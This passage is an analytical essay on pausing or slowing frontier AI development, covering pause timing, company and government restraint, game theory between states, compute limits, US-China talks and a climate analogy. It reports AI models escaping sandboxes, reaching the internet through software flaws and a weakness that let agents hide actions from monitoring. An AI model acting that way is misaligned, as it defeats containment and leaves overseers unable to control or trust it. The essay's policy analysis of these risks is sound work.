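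An early pause adds little danger, because the models in use are still weak. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of waiting carries a risk of only about 0.2%. Pausing early gives governments time for slow work such as treaties and elections, but safety researchers have to study systems quite unlike the ones they are worried about. An early pause is also the most likely to end in a damaging rebound, since most of the challenges are still to come. If nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when they need it.

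Bostrom prefers a late pause, after developers have built AGI but before they put it into wide use. A company that is ahead of its rivals could pause without any new law, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so the pause might have to be very short.

A late pause is much less attractive if an advanced model is dangerous even before its release. At the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, operating the model for one more month carries a risk of over 40%, even with no further development. Bostrom's pause works only if the developer can contain the system while studying it. It also leaves a few people in sole control of the world's most capable AI, which puts them in a good position to seize power.

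A pause could also be hard to time. In Gan's scenario, capability takes 15 months to get halfway to its final level and only three more to cover the rest. If a government started at the halfway point and took three months to decide whether to pause, capability would already have reached its final level.

The right time for a pause also depends on its purpose. If the main concern is AI takeover, the best time may be just before the most capable system goes into use. But by then propaganda, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens might already have overwhelmed governments, so a pause meant to relieve a backlog of such problems has to start while several of them are still to come.

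## Whether AI development can be slowed in practice

The timing of a pause matters only if someone can bring one about. A company can hold back its own models, a government can restrain the companies in its country, and several governments together could restrain most of the world's AI developers. By the end of 2026, companies had held back models for a few weeks at a time, while governments had mostly discussed restraints.

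In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, in response to the view that trying to slow AI is futile because somebody will always build a technology that is useful enough. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or edit babies' genes, even though no treaty obliges every country to abstain. A scientist in China who did edit babies' genes went to prison. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

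Her examples show that a profitable technology is not inevitable, but few of those technologies were under as much pressure to be developed as AI is. No company was earning billions from human cloning, and no military expected a strep vaccine to help it win a war. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Its new shareholders presumably expect it to keep releasing better models.

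### What one company can do

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, describes two ways for a company to slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using up its lead over rivals to spend more time on safety. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps while publishing safety research its rivals can use.

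Both can be done without anyone else's agreement, but they achieve little if rivals are close. If a company that is three months ahead pauses for three months, the next challenge that depends on the most capable model arrives up to three months late. By the end of the pause, its rivals have caught up, and later challenges follow at the same intervals as before.

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. In August it stopped some of this training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier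 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. Outsiders can't be sure that the repairs are complete. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

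Anthropic's pause was longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining for its next flagship model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer and more secure, and was moving over 100 more employees. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. But smaller research projects continued, and he expects them to make up some of the lost time.

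Amodei also said that no safety incident had caused the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses followed a particular failure. Both companies paused to secure their own systems, not to give governments time to deal with new weapons, propaganda and digital minds one after another. Although 11 days is long enough to patch software, governments would need much more time to negotiate a treaty.

OpenAI says its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worry a slowdown could consolidate the leading companies' power just as many other firms are trying to catch up. Both claims can be true, because a company that pauses alone loses ground, while a slowdown that binds everyone may leave the leaders ahead. Much would depend on the rules, since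 a limit on only the most capable models would help smaller firms catch up, whereas expensive tests for every model would favour the firms that could afford them.

Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for "a decent slow-down". Events in 2026 partly tested this guess. In July an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that in September Amodei called for AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed his essay. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved.

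Several of the most relevant leaders now say they are convinced, and so far the result has been pauses of a few weeks. Grace may have underestimated how much each leader's choices depend on what the others do. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply.

### What one state can do

Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a country. A government could require a developer to submit a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) before each potentially dangerous step, and neutral officials would check it and keep the developer's secrets. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in much the same way. It doesn't build them, and the manufacturers still compete. Licensing can therefore restrain every company in a country without giving the regulator control of the technology.

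Whether a licence spreads challenges out depends on which step requires it. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, each model brings one new challenge, and a safety test takes two months. If the law requires the test only before release, the developer can train its next model during the test, so each model comes out two months later but the releases are still four months apart. If the developer needs approval before it starts training the next model, the releases are six months apart. Under the first law, a government that needs six months to deal with each challenge would not start on the eighth until 14 months after it arose, while under the second it could start on each challenge as it arose.

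Amodei's proposals for American federal law include elements of both. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before they use a model internally, and before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent experts would also work inside each company, with the same access as employees, to check whether it was following the rules.

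A common objection is that regulators don't understand AI well enough. Grace replies that they don't need to just to slow it down, since badly designed rules slow things down all the time. That is probably true of a ban, but Carlsmith argues that a government also has to be able to approve systems that are safe enough, which is much harder without expertise. A regulator that couldn't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one might block the safety research that the slowdown was supposed to make time for. Carlsmith therefore prefers permanent rules that apply at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes.

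The United States had parts of such a system in 2026, but no binding limit on the pace of development. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the most capable models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry standards body to test them. In September, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

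President Trump seems unlikely to go much further. In November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle AI, but he added that people had to watch it carefully. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that people could stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

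Much would have to happen before one politician's appeal became law. But political will can change quickly, and both Carlsmith and Grace warn against treating today's politics as fixed. Grace gives the example of February 2020, when many people changed their minds about COVID-19 within weeks.

A law slowing AI development in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. It could still slow overall progress considerably if that country's companies were ahead, as American companies were in 2026. The United States would in effect be using up its lead, and the slowdown could last until foreign developers caught up. After that, American companies would probably ask the government to lift the restrictions, and the government would have a strong military reason to agree.

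### The incentives between states

In the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used, a country did better by racing, whatever its rival did. Grace shows that this depends on how dangerous the technology is. In her version, each of two countries decides whether to build powerful AI, and building uses up 1 unit. A country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if either country builds, there is a chance $q$ of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units instead.

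If the rival holds back, a country that builds can expect to gain:

$$-1 + 10(1-q) - 10q = 9 - 20q$$

This is positive only if $q$ is below 45%. If the rival builds, a country that holds back loses 10 units whether or not there is a catastrophe, while one that also builds loses $1 + 10q$ on average, so building is better for any $q$ below 90%.

If the risk of catastrophe is below 45%, each country builds regardless of what the other does. Above 90%, neither has a reason to build. In between, each does best by copying its rival, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back without a treaty to punish cheating. Grace's own example uses a risk of 50%, but she emphasises that all the numbers are invented. If each country lost 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, the lower limit would fall from 45% to about 8%.

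Carlsmith points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling in a game like this. If each government assumes the other will race, both race, and both seem to have been right. Talking to a rival is therefore worthwhile even if neither side can force the other to keep its word. But the result depends on what governments believe about the danger. A leader who thinks the risk is 1% will race in either version of the game, even if the true risk is 50%.

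### Limits on computing power

Governments that agreed to slow AI development would need a way to check that the others were complying. Most proposals focus on computing power because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to observe. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. Developers install the chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit these data centres, and the chips could be designed to report their location or block connections to more than a permitted number of other chips.

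A country could still expel the inspectors and carry on. Carlsmith thinks countries may have to deter this by threatening cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, and suggests they might even agree to build data centres where the other side could easily attack them. This would make promises more credible, but it would also give each side an obvious target in any other crisis.

Better training methods are harder to control, because researchers can develop them without much visible equipment. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer pauses, a rival with a share $s$ of its computing power catches up after:

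$$t = 8 \log_2(1/s) \text{ months}$$

The rival needs about 27 months with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and about 53 months with a hundredth. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so a rival with a tenth of the computing power could need 17 to 47 months. Progress might also slow during a pause, because researchers need chips for their experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

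For the same reason, a fixed limit on computing power would not keep capability fixed. If methods continued to improve at this rate, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months, and after two years it would be an eighth of its original level.

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. That might be long enough to relieve a queue of challenges. In the example where eight challenges arrive over 32 months, slowing AI by a third removes the queue, and the slowdown has to last four years.

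He is more worried about how rival countries would approve each other's models. A safety case may reveal how a developer trains its systems. If the United States submitted one to an international body with Chinese staff, it would have to assume that China would learn the methods and could use them in a secret project, so American officials might refuse to take part. The countries could avoid this problem by halting all development, with no approvals, but then a developer could not proceed even once its system was safe.

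Countries have cheated on arms control agreements before. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. The convention had no effective means of detecting it. A secret AI project would be easier to find than the Soviet programme if it needed a large data centre, but about as hard to find if it consisted of a few dozen researchers improving training methods.

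### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two countries most able to slow AI together. In September 2026 they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same week they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

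There seems to be no public report that this dialogue met by the end of November, although officials could have met without announcing it. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the technology's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this agreement was not in any written statement from the meeting.

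Like the separate measures discussed earlier, the military agreement restricts one use of AI without limiting growth in capability. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

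Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. These restrictions control access to chips, as an agreement to slow down would, but for a different purpose. They slow China's AI and lengthen America's lead. They would slow the most advanced AI only if American companies used the longer lead to pause. Otherwise, they give China a reason to build its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own.

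Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This is hard to reconcile with his attack on "globalist regulation", unless he meant that each country should regulate its own companies. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. However, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who thinks they may prefer to start with farm trade, where results are easier to achieve than on AI and chips.

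### Whether the pace changed in 2026

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about its earlier rate through September 2026, which is unsurprising because the pauses were so short. If the score grows by 15 points a year, an 11-day pause would hold it back by about half a point and a six-week pause by about 1.7 points, even if all research stopped. Differences this small would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between releases.

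The index also lags behind events, because it measures finished models. Most of the training for a model released in September took place before OpenAI's pause that month. Later releases showed no obvious gap either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress may even have been accelerating.

Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the pauses. Anthropic's delay is the most likely to have a visible effect, because it postpones the pretraining that a generation of models depends on. Any effect will appear in the models Anthropic releases in 2027.

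A pause by only one company may not give governments any more time, because its rivals may cross the same thresholds on the original dates. If every leading company had paused for six weeks just after the fourth of the eight challenges arrived, the wait for a decision on the eighth would have been 12.5 months instead of 14. If only one had paused and its rivals had kept to the original dates, the wait would still have been 14 months.

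The pauses showed that a company can stop its most advanced training within days of a failure and restart it later, as Carlsmith's approach would require. They provide little evidence about whether companies would stop for years, or would stop because a parliament had not kept up with AI development.

### Fossil fuels as a shared driver

People have been trying for much longer to slow another shared driver, the burning of fossil fuels, which warms the climate, makes the oceans more acidic and pollutes the air. Most of the world's governments signed a convention on climate change in 1992, when annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were between 22 and 23 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that tracks emissions, put the figure for 2025 at about 38 billion, roughly two-thirds higher.

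The effort achieved something. Global emissions grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s and by less than 1% a year in the decade to 2024. Britain has more than halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, though partly by importing goods that it used to make. But global emissions are still rising.

Emissions work much like the threshold model. Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. At recent rates of about 42 billion tonnes a year, including deforestation, another half a degree of warming takes about 26 years. If emissions halved, it would take about 53. We would reach every temperature-dependent threshold later, and the time between them would double.

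Each kind of damage also has its own remedies. Power stations can remove sulphur dioxide from their smoke without burning less coal. Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations have fallen by over 90% since 1990, partly for this reason and partly because many stations switched to gas. The fall has saved many lives, but removing sulphur dioxide does not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and it makes warming slightly worse because sulphur particles reflect some sunlight.

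Some scientists have proposed putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere, which would probably cool the planet within a year or two. The cooling would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, because seawater would still absorb about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit and react with it to form carbonic acid. The pH of the surface ocean has fallen by about 0.1 since the Industrial Revolution, which means about a quarter more hydrogen ions. If people later stopped adding particles, much of the warming that the particles had offset would return within a decade or two. Only burning less fossil fuel or capturing the carbon dioxide deals with both problems. Similarly, a filter that blocks questions about viruses makes an engineered pandemic less likely but does not make an AI takeover harder.

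The two drivers are also hard to slow for similar reasons. Both greatly benefit the people who use them, while much of the harm falls on others. A country that cuts back alone bears the full loss but gets only part of the benefit, and its rivals may respond by selling more.

AI has far fewer suppliers, however. Dozens of countries produce coal, oil or gas, and billions of people burn them, but ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Protecting the ozone layer was easier because a small number of chemical companies made most of the gases destroying it and could sell substitutes. Countries have phased out almost 99% of those gases since the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Carlsmith discusses narrower "tool" systems, which lack either general ability or the freedom to act on their own, as a possible substitute for the most dangerous AI. He suspects that people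 would have to give up more of AI's benefits than supporters of the idea hope.

Carbon dioxide emissions are easier to measure than progress in AI. Governments can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and a tonne of coal releases about as much carbon dioxide today as it did in 1992. But the same chip can train a more capable model each year as methods improve.
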